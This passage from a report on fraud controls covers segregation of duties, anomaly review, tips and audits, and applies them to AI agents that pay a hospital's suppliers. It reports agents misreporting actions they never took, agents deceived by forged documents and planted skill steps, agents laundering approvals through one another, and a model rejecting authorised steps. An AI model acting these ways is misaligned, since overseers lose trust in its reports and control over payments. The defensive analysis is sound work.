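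The loss was real but is weak evidence about procedural camouflage, because the transfer did not resemble any routine payment and nobody had deliberately given Grok the job of making payments. It fits Hardy's confused deputy much better, since the attacker had no right to the tokens and used Grok's authority to move them. None of these reports describes an agent paying a false supplier invoice for a company. Few finance departments let agents release payments yet, so thieves have had few opportunities.

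### Whether newer models believe false claims

Newer models follow planted instructions much less often, but they may not be better at recognizing lies. *Toward Safety-Aware AI Agents in Realistic Social Engineering Attack Scenarios* (2026) tested agents in November against impersonation and requests to transfer funds. Adding prompt injection to the deception changed some models' results much more than others', and the study suggests that resisting social engineering and resisting technical attacks are separate abilities. If so, a low attack success rate on planted instructions is weak evidence of how an agent would handle a well-written fake notice of new bank details.

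The same benchmark records whether an agent verifies a claim without being told to, and whether it reports actions it never took. One agent said it had already called the police when it had not used any tool. If a hospital trusted its agent's statement that it had checked with the supplier, it could make the same mistake Claudius made with the vote, so the hospital would need to check the log of tool calls instead.

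*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from PromptArmor, which sells AI security services, reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider during realistic office work. The models include Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which PromptArmor says no other known benchmark has successfully attacked. The benchmark's attackers try to steal data or manipulate systems, so the results are more relevant to planted instructions than to false invoices.

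## Segregation of duties

An AI agent that believes a false notice of new bank details can do less harm if someone else must approve the hospital's payment. Organizations have divided sensitive work this way since long before computers. The practice can fail even when everyone involved is human, and agents change some of the conditions it relies on.

### How many parties a fraud needs

Segregation of duties at level k means that a sensitive task takes at least k distinct parties to complete. The usual level is k = 2, so nobody can both start and approve a payment. This number includes everyone who has to act, whether they are dishonest or deceived.

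An organization can have a different k for each kind of fraud. At least six people handle the hospital's glove purchase, and an employee who wanted the hospital to pay for imaginary gloves would need several of them to cooperate. The clerk who edits the supplier record can redirect a real payment alone, so k = 1 for that fraud. In Dixon, k was 1 for almost every kind of fraud, because Rita Crundwell handled all of the city's finances.

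The parties also have to be distinct in practice. One person with two logins counts as one party, and so may two people if one can order the other to sign. This happened at a company in the SEC's investigation, where an employee told subordinates to approve the wire transfers.

A second party protects the organization when it gains nothing from the harmful step, it has some information that the first party does not control, and nobody who wants the step to go ahead can override its refusal.

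### From accounting to computing

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) notes that the practice began in accounting and financial work. Saltzer and Schroeder brought a version of it into computing in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They argued that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one because different people can hold the keys, so that no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to open it. Their principle therefore covers a keyholder who has been tricked as well as one who is dishonest.

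Clark and Wilson applied the accounting practice more directly in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). Military systems were designed mainly to keep secrets, but businesses worried more about false entries in their records. In one of the paper's examples, different people place an order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorize the payment. A computer can't detect whether the goods arrived, so its records match what is in the storeroom only if different people report on separate parts of the purchase.

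Clark and Wilson added that whoever certifies a procedure should not be allowed to run it. They also suggested choosing the people for a task at random, so that a dishonest employee can't know in advance who else will be chosen.

### Two officials and one bribe

Adding a second official made bribery more common in a laboratory test of this practice. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, had 192 participants in Munich play a game for ten rounds with the same partners. The "four-eyes principle" is the requirement that two people agree.

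In each round, a briber could offer an official up to 12 units of money, and the software tripled the offer. An official who rejected it kept only the original amount, and the rest went to the public. An official who accepted it could keep the money with or without doing the briber a favor. The favor earned the briber 16 units, cost the official 4 and cost the public 24. The public was either other participants or the charity Doctors Without Borders. The instructions did not mention bribery.

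In half the sessions, two officials decided together. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and decided again. If they still disagreed, they could chat for a minute. Continued disagreement counted as a refusal, so either official could veto the deal.

| Who decided | Share of the tripled bribe that each official received | Average bribe | Deals completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One official, with one briber | All of it | 3.18 | 25% |
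| One official, with two bribers taking turns | All of it | 3.16 | 25% |
| Two officials, with one briber | All of it | 3.58 | 47% |
| Two officials, with two bribers | Half | 4.15 | 42% |

If two officials had each independently agreed to a quarter of the deals, both would have agreed to only about 6%. Schikora concludes that pairs were better at finding the strategy that paid best over ten rounds, which was to reward large bribes so that more would follow. A selfish official who ignored later rounds would have taken the money and done nothing in return, and the public would have lost much less. Part of the increase may therefore be due to pairs keeping corrupt bargains more reliably rather than having fewer scruples.

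The experiment is strong evidence that a right of veto isn't enough. It is weaker evidence about a hospital's second approver, because both of Schikora's officials profited from the bribe. They also worked as a pair for all ten rounds, whereas a hospital can rotate its staff.

*Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment* (Bühren, Li and colleagues, 2015) compared individuals with groups in China and Germany. Groups were more corrupt both when offering bribes and when taking them. By contrast, in an experiment by Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2018), two potential bribers who both had to agree to a bribe paid fewer bribes than a single briber did, but only when they played repeatedly.

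In *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, Horten (2018) noticed that group members could talk to each other in the experiments where groups were more corrupt, but Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's bribers could not. To test whether talking explained the difference, Horten ran an experiment with 177 people at the University of Passau. A bribe succeeded only if two officials both accepted it, and some pairs could chat for 30 seconds first.

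| | No chat | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Bribes that an individual official accepted | 50% | 52% |
| Bribes that both officials accepted | 25% | 41% |
| Pairs that made the same choice | 50% | 79% |

Chatting hardly changed how willing each official was to take a bribe, but it made the two more likely to choose the same way. When they couldn't chat, each accepted about half the time, independently of the other, so both accepted a quarter of the time. Chatting raised the correlation between their decisions from about 0 to about 0.6.

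Horten's study is a student seminar paper, and its stakes were low. Players received snacks instead of the sums on the screen, and the harm to society was a torn sheet of paper. The significance test (p = 0.025) also treats every bribe as independent, although the same people decided in up to five rounds. The acceptance rates are therefore weak evidence about real officials. The effect of talking is more believable because players were chosen at random to chat, and it would explain why the earlier experiments disagreed.

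### Override and collusion in real frauds

The ACFE asked fraud examiners to name the main weakness that contributed to each of their cases. The most common answer was a lack of internal controls, at 33%. In 19% of cases, someone overrode an existing control, and in 18% the main weakness was a lack of management review. The share for overrides was 19% or 20% for ordinary employees, managers and owners alike. Examiners could name only one main weakness per case, so override may have played a smaller part in many other cases.

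About half of the frauds involved more than one person.

| People who took part | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

The ACFE suggests that people who work together can get around controls more easily. That is plausible, but large frauds may also need more people. These figures also don't mean that collusion defeated a division of duties in half of the cases, because bribery always involves a second person and many of the accomplices were outsiders. When examiners said who else took part, 48% of the answers were other employees and 29% were suppliers. A buyer who takes a kickback for agreeing to an inflated price needs no help from the storekeeper or the accounts clerk. Of the cases involving fraudsters who worked in purchasing, 83% involved corruption.

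Segregation of duties is not among the 18 controls whose effects the ACFE estimates. The closest are management review and a policy of rotating jobs or requiring vacations. The median loss was $84,000 in organizations with management review and $186,000 in those without it. For rotation or required vacations, the figures were $65,000 and $128,000. As with the ACFE's other comparisons, the organizations may have differed in other ways. Rotation could plausibly reduce losses because it breaks up partnerships like those in Schikora's experiment and lets a new person see the records, as happened when Kathe Swanson covered for Crundwell.

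Only 8% of the victims with fewer than 100 employees had such a policy, compared with 32% of larger ones. A company with one bookkeeper can't divide the bookkeeper's job. An AI agent could serve as a second party at little cost, provided its mistakes differ enough from the bookkeeper's.

### When two checkers miss the same fraud

Suppose two checkers each miss a share m of frauds. Let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if both checkers always miss the same frauds. For two yes-or-no events that are equally common, the correlation is the share of cases in which both happen, minus m², divided by m(1 − m). Rearranging gives:

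share missed by both = m² + r × m(1 − m)

If each checker misses 20%, this is 0.04 + 0.16r.

| Correlation between misses | Frauds that both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 8.8% | 56% |
| 0.6 | 13.6% | 32% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

The hospital pays for two checks, but at r = 0.6, roughly the correlation among Horten's officials who could chat, the second check removes only a third of the losses that the first would leave.

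A second checker also blocks some honest payments. If each checker wrongly blocks 5% of honest payments and either can stop a payment, two independent checkers block 9.75%. If their false alarms have a correlation of 0.6, they block about 6.9%. Making checkers more independent catches more fraud but may also delay payments to more honest suppliers.

The formula assumes that neither person becomes less careful because the other is there. If both relax and miss 40% instead of 20%, then at r = 0.6 they jointly miss 30.4%, more than the 20% one careful checker would miss. The purchasing and accounting staff in the SEC's investigation may have relied on each other in this way.

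### A second agent as the approver

One agent could prepare payments and another approve them. According to Jing, Microsoft recommends a similar arrangement for financial services in its guidance on adopting cloud computing. An agent has no use for a share of the stolen money, so in that respect it is a better approver than Schikora's officials.

Different language models make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 of them in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among the three wrong options, they would have matched only a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors, but the errors of larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even across companies.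 In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. Models acting as judges favored the answers of models that resembled them.

The 60% covers only cases where both models were already wrong, so it is not a value for r, which depends on how often both are wrong about the same case. Multiple-choice questions also differ from false invoices, and the models tested are older than the ones a hospital would use today. The tests of deceptive emails described earlier gave conflicting results on whether an attack that fools one company's model also fools others. Nobody seems to have measured r for false notices of new bank details, so the hospital shouldn't assume that it is close to 0.

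Buying the second model from another company may not be enough either. Two models given the same rules can share a blind spot, as most of the models in Litvak's test did when told to rely on matching domains.

The hospital has more control over what the second agent reads. It could show the approver the proposed payment and the hospital's own records but withhold the supplier's email. The approver would then see that the account had changed, and the email's wording could not persuade it that the change was normal. It still could not tell a genuine change from a false one, so it would have to pass every change to someone who could check.

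Horten's experiment suggests why free conversation between the agents is risky. In the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, the supervising agent accepted the forged board notes only after discussing them with Claudius. A safer approver would receive a form with the payee, account and amount, and return only a yes or no.

Jing also cites an industry analysis warning that agents can in effect approve their own requests by passing them through one another. Suppose agent A wants to make a payment, gets agent B to submit the request, and then approves it. The record has two names on it, but A made both decisions. To prevent this, the payment software has to trace each request back to the agent that first proposed it.

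That is possible only if each agent has its own identity. Gong and colleagues propose registering every running copy of an agent separately and naming a person accountable for each one. If a hospital's two agents share one login, the hospital's records can't show that two parties acted.

### A person as the approver

A human approver probably makes different mistakes from a language model, which lowers r, but the advantage depends on what the approver reads. If the agent that read a thief's email also writes the approver's summary, the thief has influenced everything the approver sees. The approver needs at least one fact from another source, such as the account the hospital used last month. Even then, someone with hundreds of requests to approve may stop reading them.

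The approver's refusal must also stop the payment. Guda and colleagues point out that Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the people who oversee a high-risk AI system to have the authority to stop it, and that the article calls for stronger oversight of more autonomous systems. These duties will not apply before December 2027, and an agent that pays a hospital's suppliers would probably not count as high-risk, but the hospital would still be sensible to follow the same principle.

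An approval can also become outdated. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a message that waits in a queue while the recipient's contact details change. Similarly, if a manager approves the glove invoice on Monday and the agent changes the bank account in the supplier record on Wednesday, Thursday's payment run could send the money to an account the manager never saw. The approval should therefore cover one exact account and amount, and lapse if either changes.

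### Fixed rules outside the model

The other party can also be an ordinary program that applies fixed rules. It might allow payments only to accounts in the supplier record, up to the amount of an open purchase order. An outsider can't flatter or hurry the program, and it counts as a separate party as long as the agent can't change it.

In Gong and colleagues' design, a separate program must approve any payment an agent proposes. If it approves, it issues a digital token that works once, only for that exact payment, and soon expires. The payment system checks the token again before it sends the money. If the agent changes the recipient after approval, the token no longer matches the payment and the payment fails.

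Gong and colleagues tested the design on 36 invented attacks in four areas of finance. The attacks included excessive amounts, swapped recipients, missing approvals and attempts to reuse an old authorization.

| Arrangement | Attacks accepted, of 36 | Honest transactions accepted, of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| No independent check | 36 | 8 |
| Common policy checks in the software that runs the agent | 20 | 8 |
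| Separate program with single-use tokens | 0 | 8 |

The test involved no language model, and Gong and colleagues note that a perfect score is expected when a rule is mandatory. It shows that the program enforces its rules, but not how often a real agent would be attacked or deceived. The test also included only eight honest transactions, too few to estimate how often the rules would block honest ones in everyday use. In September 2026, Jing published a test of a similar gate for computer commands. The gate greatly reduced successful attacks but wrongly refused 11.1% of harmless tasks.

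A fixed rule that allows payments only to accounts in the supplier record does not prevent invoice fraud once a thief's account is in that record. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that enforcing an authorization cannot make it legitimate. If the agent can edit the supplier record, it can add a payee and then pay it, and k falls back to 1. The hospital should therefore require a second party for changes to the record as well as for payments.

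The software could also release no more than $1,000 in total to any new account during the first 30 days. This would reduce the loss in the earlier example of weekly glove payments from $24,000 to at most $1,000, but every honest supplier that changed banks would have to wait for the rest of its money.

Official guidance supports segregation of duties but barely addresses who counts as a party when software acts. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) includes separation of duties as control AC-5 in SP 800-53, its catalogue of security controls. Under AC-5, organizations must identify which duties of individuals need separating and set access rights to match. In August 2025, NIST proposed adapting the catalogue to AI, with separate versions for single agents and for groups of agents. Guidance from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes software security standards, is more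 specific about enforcement. Jing reports that OWASP's standard for verifying AI systems requires application code or a policy program, not the model, to decide what an agent may access.

### CaMeL's planner and reader

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a system that divides an agent's work between two language models, a planner and a reader. The planner receives only the principal's request and decides which tools to use. The reader processes text from outsiders but can't use any tools.

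Suppose the hospital asks CaMeL to pay this week's glove invoice. The planner writes a short program to find the invoice, extract the order number and amount, compare them with the purchase order and schedule the payment. The reader then extracts the two values from the invoice. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the hospital's policies before every tool call.

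An instruction hidden in an invoice can't add a step to the program, because the planner never reads the invoice. The model that does read it might still be fooled into returning a false amount or account number. But the software tracks where each value came from, so a policy can forbid payments to any account number that arrived by email. A check by two approvers who read the same letter depends on them making different mistakes. CaMeL depends on this much less, because the model that a thief can reach has no power to act.

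This division is hard to apply to third-party workflows, because a skill is text from an outsider that is supposed to add steps. The invoice skill is of little use if only the reader sees it, since the planner needs its instructions to process an invoice. But if the planner reads the skill, the step that copies the supplier list to an outside server can become part of the plan.

Zhou and Zhang argue that information an agent finds while working may influence its decisions without giving it new authority. This distinction could help, since a skill could then suggest steps while the hospital authorized each one. Zhou and Zhang also describe SkillGuard, a system that compares what a skill does with its declared capabilities and the permissions granted for the session. Another system, SkillScope, repeats tasks to find which of a skill's actions go beyond what the task needs, and then modifies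 the skill.

Permissions have to be quite specific to stop the copying step. If the invoice skill needs the internet, for example to look up exchange rates, a general permission to go online also lets it send out the supplier list. A rule that the list may go only to the hospital's bank would block the transfer. Zhou and Zhang stress that such a rule must also bind every tool and every other agent that receives the data. Otherwise the skill could pass the list to an agent without the rule.

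A skill can also undo segregation by supplying the instructions for both duties. Suppose it tells one agent to prepare payments and another to approve any payment whose form is complete. Two agents then act on every payment, but the skill's author has decided what both will do, so k = 1. Clark and Wilson's rule that nobody should both certify a procedure and run it suggests that the hospital should write the approver's instructions itself, even if it uses a third party's instructions for preparing payments.

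## Anomaly review, and why tips find more

In anomaly review, an auditor or a program searches the records for entries that differ from the usual pattern. This normally happens after the money has left, so the reviewer, unlike a second approver, doesn't have to decide while a supplier waits for payment. The search can also cover a whole year of payments at once. But it finds a fraud only if the fraud looks unusual in the records, and thieves who use procedural camouflage try to make it look ordinary.

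### What reviewers search for

The simplest search is for duplicates, such as two equal payments to one supplier. The hospital's weekly glove bills of $4,800 would all match one another, so a useful program also compares the invoice and order numbers. Reviewers also look for round sums, because a quantity multiplied by a price seldom comes to exactly $5,000, while people who invent a figure often choose a round one. A search for round sums would have picked out Rita Crundwell's $350,000 payment for a sewer project that didn't exist, but probably also many honest transfers between the city's accounts.

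Another test counts first digits. When amounts range from a few dollars to millions, more of them tend to start with a low digit than with a high one. Benford's law predicts that a share log₁₀(1 + 1/d) will start with the digit d. For the digit 4, this gives:

log₁₀(1 + 1/4) ≈ 0.097, or about 969 of 10,000 invoices

Suppose a clerk who can approve invoices below $5,000 slips 200 false ones, each for between $4,000 and $4,999, into a year's 10,000 invoices. About 1,150 invoice amounts would then start with a 4, and chance would seldom move that count by more than 60. Twenty false invoices would raise the count by only 18, which nobody would notice. Redirecting a payment doesn't change the count at all, because the real supplier set the amount.

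Reviewers can also look for departures from the prescribed steps, such as an invoice that arrives before the order is placed, but these are common in honest work. Fluxicon's *Case Study* (2023), from a company that makes software for this kind of review, describes an audit of purchasing at the City of Vienna. In about 7% of cases, the invoice was recorded first and staff entered the order later. The auditors concluded that some employees were buying things without prior authorization. A thief who did the same would have been hard to pick out among so many similar cases.

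### What a bank's purchasing log revealed

*A Field Study on the Use of Process Mining of Event Logs* (Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, 2014) tested sequence review on purchasing records from a leading global bank. The researchers found payments that nobody had approved, breaches of segregation of duties, and breaches of the bank's own purchasing procedures. The bank's internal auditors had missed all of these when they examined the same data by conventional methods. *Process mining of event logs in internal auditing* (Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, 2012) had reported a similar result from a major European financial company, which may have been the same bank.

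Process mining uses a program to reconstruct how work was actually done from an event log, which is a record that software automatically makes of each action, its time and the person who carried it out. In *Internal Auditing and Process Mining*, Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi give the example of an invoice for $120 dated February 10. The log shows that an employee named Mike entered it on February 12 for $100. Twenty minutes later, a colleague named John raised the amount to $120, and one minute after that he signed the invoice. An auditor who saw only the finished invoice would know none of this. Employees normally have no control over the log, even though they choose what to type into an invoice.

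That paper and an earlier one give more detail about a log from a large European financial institution. Their counts match, so they probably used the same data. In *Business Process Mining for Internal Fraud Risk Reduction*, Jans, Lybaert and colleagues studied individual lines of purchase orders. They took a random sample of 10,000 from 402,108 lines that had led to invoices in Belgium in 2007. The log for the sample contained 62,531 actions by 290 people.

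Employees had combined only seven types of action into 161 different sequences. The five most common sequences covered 82% of the lines.

| Sequence | Share of lines | Did anyone record receiving goods? |
|---|---|---|
| Create order, sign, release, invoice, pay | 30.7% | No |
| Create order, sign, release, goods, invoice, pay | 25.3% | Yes |
| Create order, change it, sign, release, goods, invoice, pay | 13.9% | Yes |
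| Create order, change it, sign, release, invoice, pay | 6.3% | No |
| Create order, release, change it, invoice, pay | 6.0% | No |

Releasing an order means giving the final approval staff need to send it to the supplier. An expert at the company confirmed that all of these sequences followed its procedures.

The researchers then checked the log against specific rules. Every payment had an invoice with the same reference number, and every order that needed both a signature and a release had been signed and released by different people. But in 21 cases, the person who released the order had also recorded the arrival of the goods. The company's software was not set up to prevent this.

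Some apparent breaches turned out to be harmless. In three cases, the goods seemed to have arrived after a signature but before the release. The researchers found that the order had already been released once. Signatures and releases applied to a whole order, so a change to another line could trigger a new signature and release.

These studies are good evidence that reviewing a complete log reveals control failures that auditors otherwise miss, but much weaker evidence about fraud. The published findings are broken rules and missing approvals, and none establishes that anyone stole money. The European company's compliance department had no fraud cases on file for purchasing, which is partly why the researchers chose to study it. Without known frauds in the data, nobody could work out what share of frauds the method would catch.

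### Why camouflaged fraud is the hardest to find

Jans and colleagues suggest that auditors examine rare sequences by hand, assuming that cases that differ from the rest are more likely to be fraudulent. That assumption is reasonable for careless buying or clumsy theft. Jans and Eulerich (2022), in *Process Mining for Financial Auditing*, similarly advise auditors planning their year to look for processes with many variants, and they associate highly structured processes with lower risk. But a highly structured process is also easier for a thief to learn, because there are fewer ways to get it wrong.

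The most common sequence in the European company's log contained no record of goods received. An employee decided for each order whether that record was required. An employee who billed the company through a sham supplier could therefore have turned the requirement off, and the fraud would have followed the most common sequence.

The fifth sequence also leaves room for fraud, because staff changed the order after its release. Jans and colleagues describe how an employee could work with a supplier to raise orders by small amounts after the last approval, always within the permitted margin, and take a share of the extra money. They point out that the log would record each change. An auditor would still have to pick out the dishonest changes from hundreds of honest ones.

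A redirected glove payment would be even harder to find. None of the seven actions in the log was an edit to the supplier record, so someone reviewing the log could not have distinguished the payment from any other line for which goods had arrived.

### Twenty frauds among 100,000 payments

Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when fraud is rare. If p is the share of payments that are fraudulent, d the test's detection rate and f its false alarm rate, then:

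share of flagged payments that are fraudulent = p × d ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Suppose the hospital makes 100,000 payments and 20 are fraudulent. A test that detects 90% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments will flag 18 frauds and about 1,000 honest payments, so fewer than 2% of its flags will be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 5,500 honest payments.

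If camouflage cuts the detection rate to 10%, the test flags 2 frauds and still flags about 1,000 honest payments.

| | Ordinary fraud | Camouflaged fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | 90% | 10% |
| Frauds flagged, of 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Honest payments flagged | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Hours of review, at 30 minutes per flag | 509 | 501 |
| Hours per fraud found | 28 | 250 |

At $40 an hour, finding an ordinary fraud costs about $1,100, which is worth paying to expose a theft of $4,800, but finding a camouflaged one costs about $10,000. The test is still ten times better than picking payments at random, but a hospital that looked only at the cost might reasonably stop using it.

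Mieke Jans, answering questions on the BPM Conference website, agreed that comparing a log with the rules produces more deviations than anyone can inspect by hand. The auditor must either take a sample or find a partly automated way to separate harmless exceptions from real anomalies. In *Audit focused process mining*, Alrefai proposes ranking the flagged cases by risk, because testing every transaction overloads auditors with information.

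Grouping the flags by employee can help. Chiu and Jans (2019), in *Process Mining of event logs*, examined the complete log of a large European bank and looked for employees involved in several possible violations. If the 1,000 false alarms in the example fall evenly on 100 clerks, each clerk has about ten. A clerk who committed all 18 of the detected frauds would have 28 flags and stand out. With camouflage, the same clerk would have 12 and probably escape notice.

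A better remedy is to choose a feature that the fraud can't avoid. Anyone who redirects a payment through the supplier record has to change the account number. If the hospital changes 100 account numbers a year and three of the changes are fraudulent, a reviewer who looks at every change sees all three frauds and only 97 honest changes. The reviewer still has to tell them apart, but has 100 cases to check instead of 1,000.

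### Tips and what they depend on

Despite all these tests, people who suspect something and report it uncover far more fraud than automated monitoring does. In its 2026 survey of fraud examiners, the ACFE asked how each organization first detected the fraud.

| How the fraud first came to light | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Tip | 43% |
| Internal audit | 15% |
| Management review | 13% |
| Examination of documents | 5% |
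| Account reconciliation | 5% |
| Automated monitoring of transactions or data | 3% |
| External audit | 2% |

Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. Employees' tips therefore exposed about 24% of all the frauds, roughly eight times as many as automated monitoring.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to monitoring, because every victim had people who might report a fraud but only 49% had proactive data monitoring. Even if all the automated detections came from those organizations, monitoring found only about 6% of their cases. The frauds it found had lasted a median of 7 months, compared with 12 for those found through tips. Monitoring may also deter some thieves or prompt an auditor to look more closely. Organizations with monitoring lost a median of $70,000 per fraud, compared with $150,000 for those without it, although the two groups may have differed in other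 ways.

Tips clearly find more fraud, but the survey also can't show how many false alarms come with each correct tip. It includes only confirmed frauds, so it leaves out every tip that led nowhere or accused an honest colleague.

Tips probably work well against camouflaged fraud because the informant often knows something that isn't in the payment records. A supplier knows its money hasn't arrived, and a storekeeper knows no gloves came on the day somebody signed for 400 boxes. According to the ACFE, 84% of the fraudsters had displayed at least one behavioral warning sign. That figure comes from examiners who already knew who was guilty, and many honest employees must display the same signs. But a colleague can notice a sign and then check the paperwork, while a program that has only payment data can't do either.

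People also need a way to report suspected fraud. Among organizations with at least 100 employees, 85% had a hotline or similar channel, compared with 24% of smaller ones. Informants who used a formal channel mostly chose an online form (46%) or email (34%), and 23% telephoned.

The ACFE also states that employees whose organizations gave them fraud training were more than twice as likely to submit a useful tip, which is a larger effect than its survey supports. Its evidence is that 71% of the employees who gave tips had received training and 29% had not. But 67% of the organizations in the survey trained their employees, so most of the employees who gave tips would have had training even if it made no difference. After allowing for that, trained employees were only about 1.2 times as likely to give a tip, so training may still help.

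### Surprise audits and enforced leave

An embezzler who controls a routine can prepare for a check that comes on a known date. Suppose a cashier takes $500 from a cash drawer after each monthly count and puts it back two days before the next one. Every monthly count will be correct, but an auditor who arrives unannounced on a random day has about a nine in ten chance of finding the drawer short. This advantage comes entirely from the date, so the surprise auditor needs no more skill than the regular one.

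The ACFE found surprise audits at 44% of victim organizations. The median loss there was $74,000 and the median duration was 8 months, compared with $149,000 and 16 months at organizations without them. Frauds were also shorter at organizations that rotated jobs or required vacations, with a median of 8 months compared with 12. These figures don't prove that the policies caused the differences, and the same is true of the survey's other comparisons.

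Enforced leave could plausibly work, though, because many frauds need regular attention, such as intercepting a supplier's letter or explaining a missing payment. During a vacation, somebody else opens the mail and answers the phone. Some thieves apparently recognize the danger, since the ACFE lists refusal to take vacations among the warning signs with the highest losses, at a median of $250,000.

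An employee's absence can expose fraud only if the replacement does the whole job and gets the records from their source. Otherwise the absent employee still controls what the replacement sees. Crundwell's absences exposed nothing until the colleague covering for her asked the bank for every statement.

A surprise audit has a similar limit, because auditors who examine only invoices that the thief wrote may find nothing. Surprise would also do little against a redirected supplier payment, since an outside thief has no books to put in order before the auditors come. An auditor who asked the supplier what the hospital still owed would find that fraud whether or not the audit was announced.

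### Reviewing what an agent did

An agent's log can be much more complete than the purchasing log at the European company. The software that runs the agent can store every document the agent read, every tool call and every result. If the agent changes the glove supplier's bank account, a reviewer can trace the new number back to the email it came from. If a clerk had made the change, the accounting system would record who typed the number and when, but probably not why.

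The record has to come from that software, not the agent's own summary, because an agent may report actions it never took. Jans and colleagues set aside cases in which the person under review can alter the log, since any audit would then be unreliable. The hospital can't ignore such cases if its agent has broad access to its computers, so it should store the log where the agent can't edit or delete it.

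With such a log, a reviewer can compare each action with the request that started it. If a manager asks the agent to pay the week's glove invoices, the agent does not need to copy the supplier list to an outside server, so the reviewer can question that step even if a skill presents it as routine. A change of bank details is harder to question, because paying a supplier may require updating its account. The comparison is therefore more useful against harmful steps that someone has added to a procedure than against false statements that the agent believed.

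Some traditional warning signs lose their value for AI agents. Forensic accountants often assume that employees commit fraud when few colleagues are around, for example at lunchtime, and Chiu and Jans looked for work done on weekends. But an agent may routinely work at 3 a.m. on a Sunday. Counting violations by employee also fails if one agent makes every payment. The reviewer could instead group the flags by supplier, by skill or by the outside document that led to each action. If most of the suspicious payments followed the same skill, the reviewer would have a good reason to examine that skill.

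A hospital might use a second language model as the reviewer, since no person could read everything an agent does. Two tests from 2026 give a rough idea of how accurate this might be, although neither used payment logs. Schmotz and colleagues had models screen skills before use, and Litvak had models judge emails. The table applies their detection and false alarm rates to the example of 100,000 payments with 20 frauds.

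| Test | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Frauds flagged, of 20 | Honest payments flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 screening skills | 95.6% | 2.9% | 19 | About 2,900 |
| GPT-4o-mini comparing domains in emails | 93.7% | 3.8% | 19 | About 3,800 |
| The same model when phishing emails had matching domains | 30.1% | 3.8% | 6 | About 3,800 |

Even the lower of the two false alarm rates would mean about 150 honest payments flagged for each fraud. The last row also shows that the fall in detection in the earlier example is plausible.

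These rates would be much more manageable if the model reviewed only the most consequential actions. At a false alarm rate of 2.9%, it would wrongly flag about three of the hospital's 97 honest changes of bank details. But its detection rate might be far below 95.6%, because a well-written false notice can look exactly like an honest one. The hospital could measure that rate by adding invented false notices to a copy of the log. It can't measure the rate from real frauds, because it never learns about the ones that everybody missed. The measured rate would still be too high if the invented notices were cruder than a careful thief's.

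Auditors could also imitate enforced leave. For one week, the hospital could give the same invoices to a second agent that follows instructions the hospital's staff wrote, and compare the two agents' actions. If only the first agent sent data to an outside server, the skill it used would be the likely cause. But if a thief's account is already in the supplier record, both agents will pay into it. To detect this, the replacement agent, like a replacement clerk, needs information from outside the routine.

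### Who raises the alarm when an agent does the work?

A hospital that replaces its accounts clerks with an agent also removes people who might have noticed a fraud and reported it. Employees' tips exposed about 24% of the frauds in the ACFE's survey. If automation halved the number of these tips, other methods would have to detect an additional 12% of cases. To do that alone, automated monitoring would have to find about five times as many frauds as it does now.

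The real loss could be smaller. Clerks are only some of the employees who give tips, and customers and suppliers would still complain. Fewer clerks also means fewer people in a position to embezzle. But a hospital would be unwise to count the clerks' salaries as savings without considering the fraud the clerks noticed.

An agent might fill part of this role by reporting its own suspicions. The evidence so far is mixed. Only some of the models that Sublime Security tested with the fake $88,000 invoice advised reporting it. In the Wall Street Journal's newsroom, Claudius recognized the board notes as forged, but its report did no good because it went to another agent that the same documents could persuade.

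Agents also suspect honest instructions. Opus 4.5 rejected every skill it screened that had an added step authorized by company policy. People would soon stop listening to an employee who made such accusations every week. The test measured whether the model advised against installing a skill, so it doesn't show how often an agent would send false reports to a fraud team. But it suggests that an agent that readily notices danger may be poor at recognizing when a step is authorized.

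The agent's knowledge is also narrower than a clerk's. It can compare every invoice with every earlier one, which no clerk has time to do, but it doesn't see an empty storeroom or hear a colleague boast about a new car. To replace some of what clerks noticed, the hospital could let storekeepers and ward staff send the agent remarks about deliveries. Some of them could send false remarks, so the agent should treat any remark as a reason to look further, not as proof.

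The report has to reach someone who isn't involved in the fraud. Among informants in the ACFE's survey who reported to a person, 32% first told their direct supervisor. An agent's nearest equivalent to a supervisor is the user who gave it the task. Reporting to the user works if an outsider has deceived the agent, because the user wants to know, but it fails if the user is the thief, as in Dixon's finance department, where an agent would have reported Crundwell's invoices to Crundwell.

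A separate channel to internal audit or a fraud team avoids this, and users should not be able to switch that channel off. Small organizations often have neither, so a board member or an outside accountant could receive the reports. An agent should not normally write to the police or a newspaper on its own judgment. At the error rates in the payment example, it would accuse more than 50 honest people or companies for every thief, and the principal would have no chance to correct these mistakes first.

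A useful report would include the payment, the documents the agent relied on and the reason for its suspicion. If this cut the review time for each case from 30 minutes to 5, a person could review the 1,018 flags in the example in about 85 hours instead of 509. The reviewer also needs the power to hold a payment during the review, and a way to check it without relying on the suspicious document. For a new bank account, that usually means asking the supplier.

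## Callback verification and human confirmation

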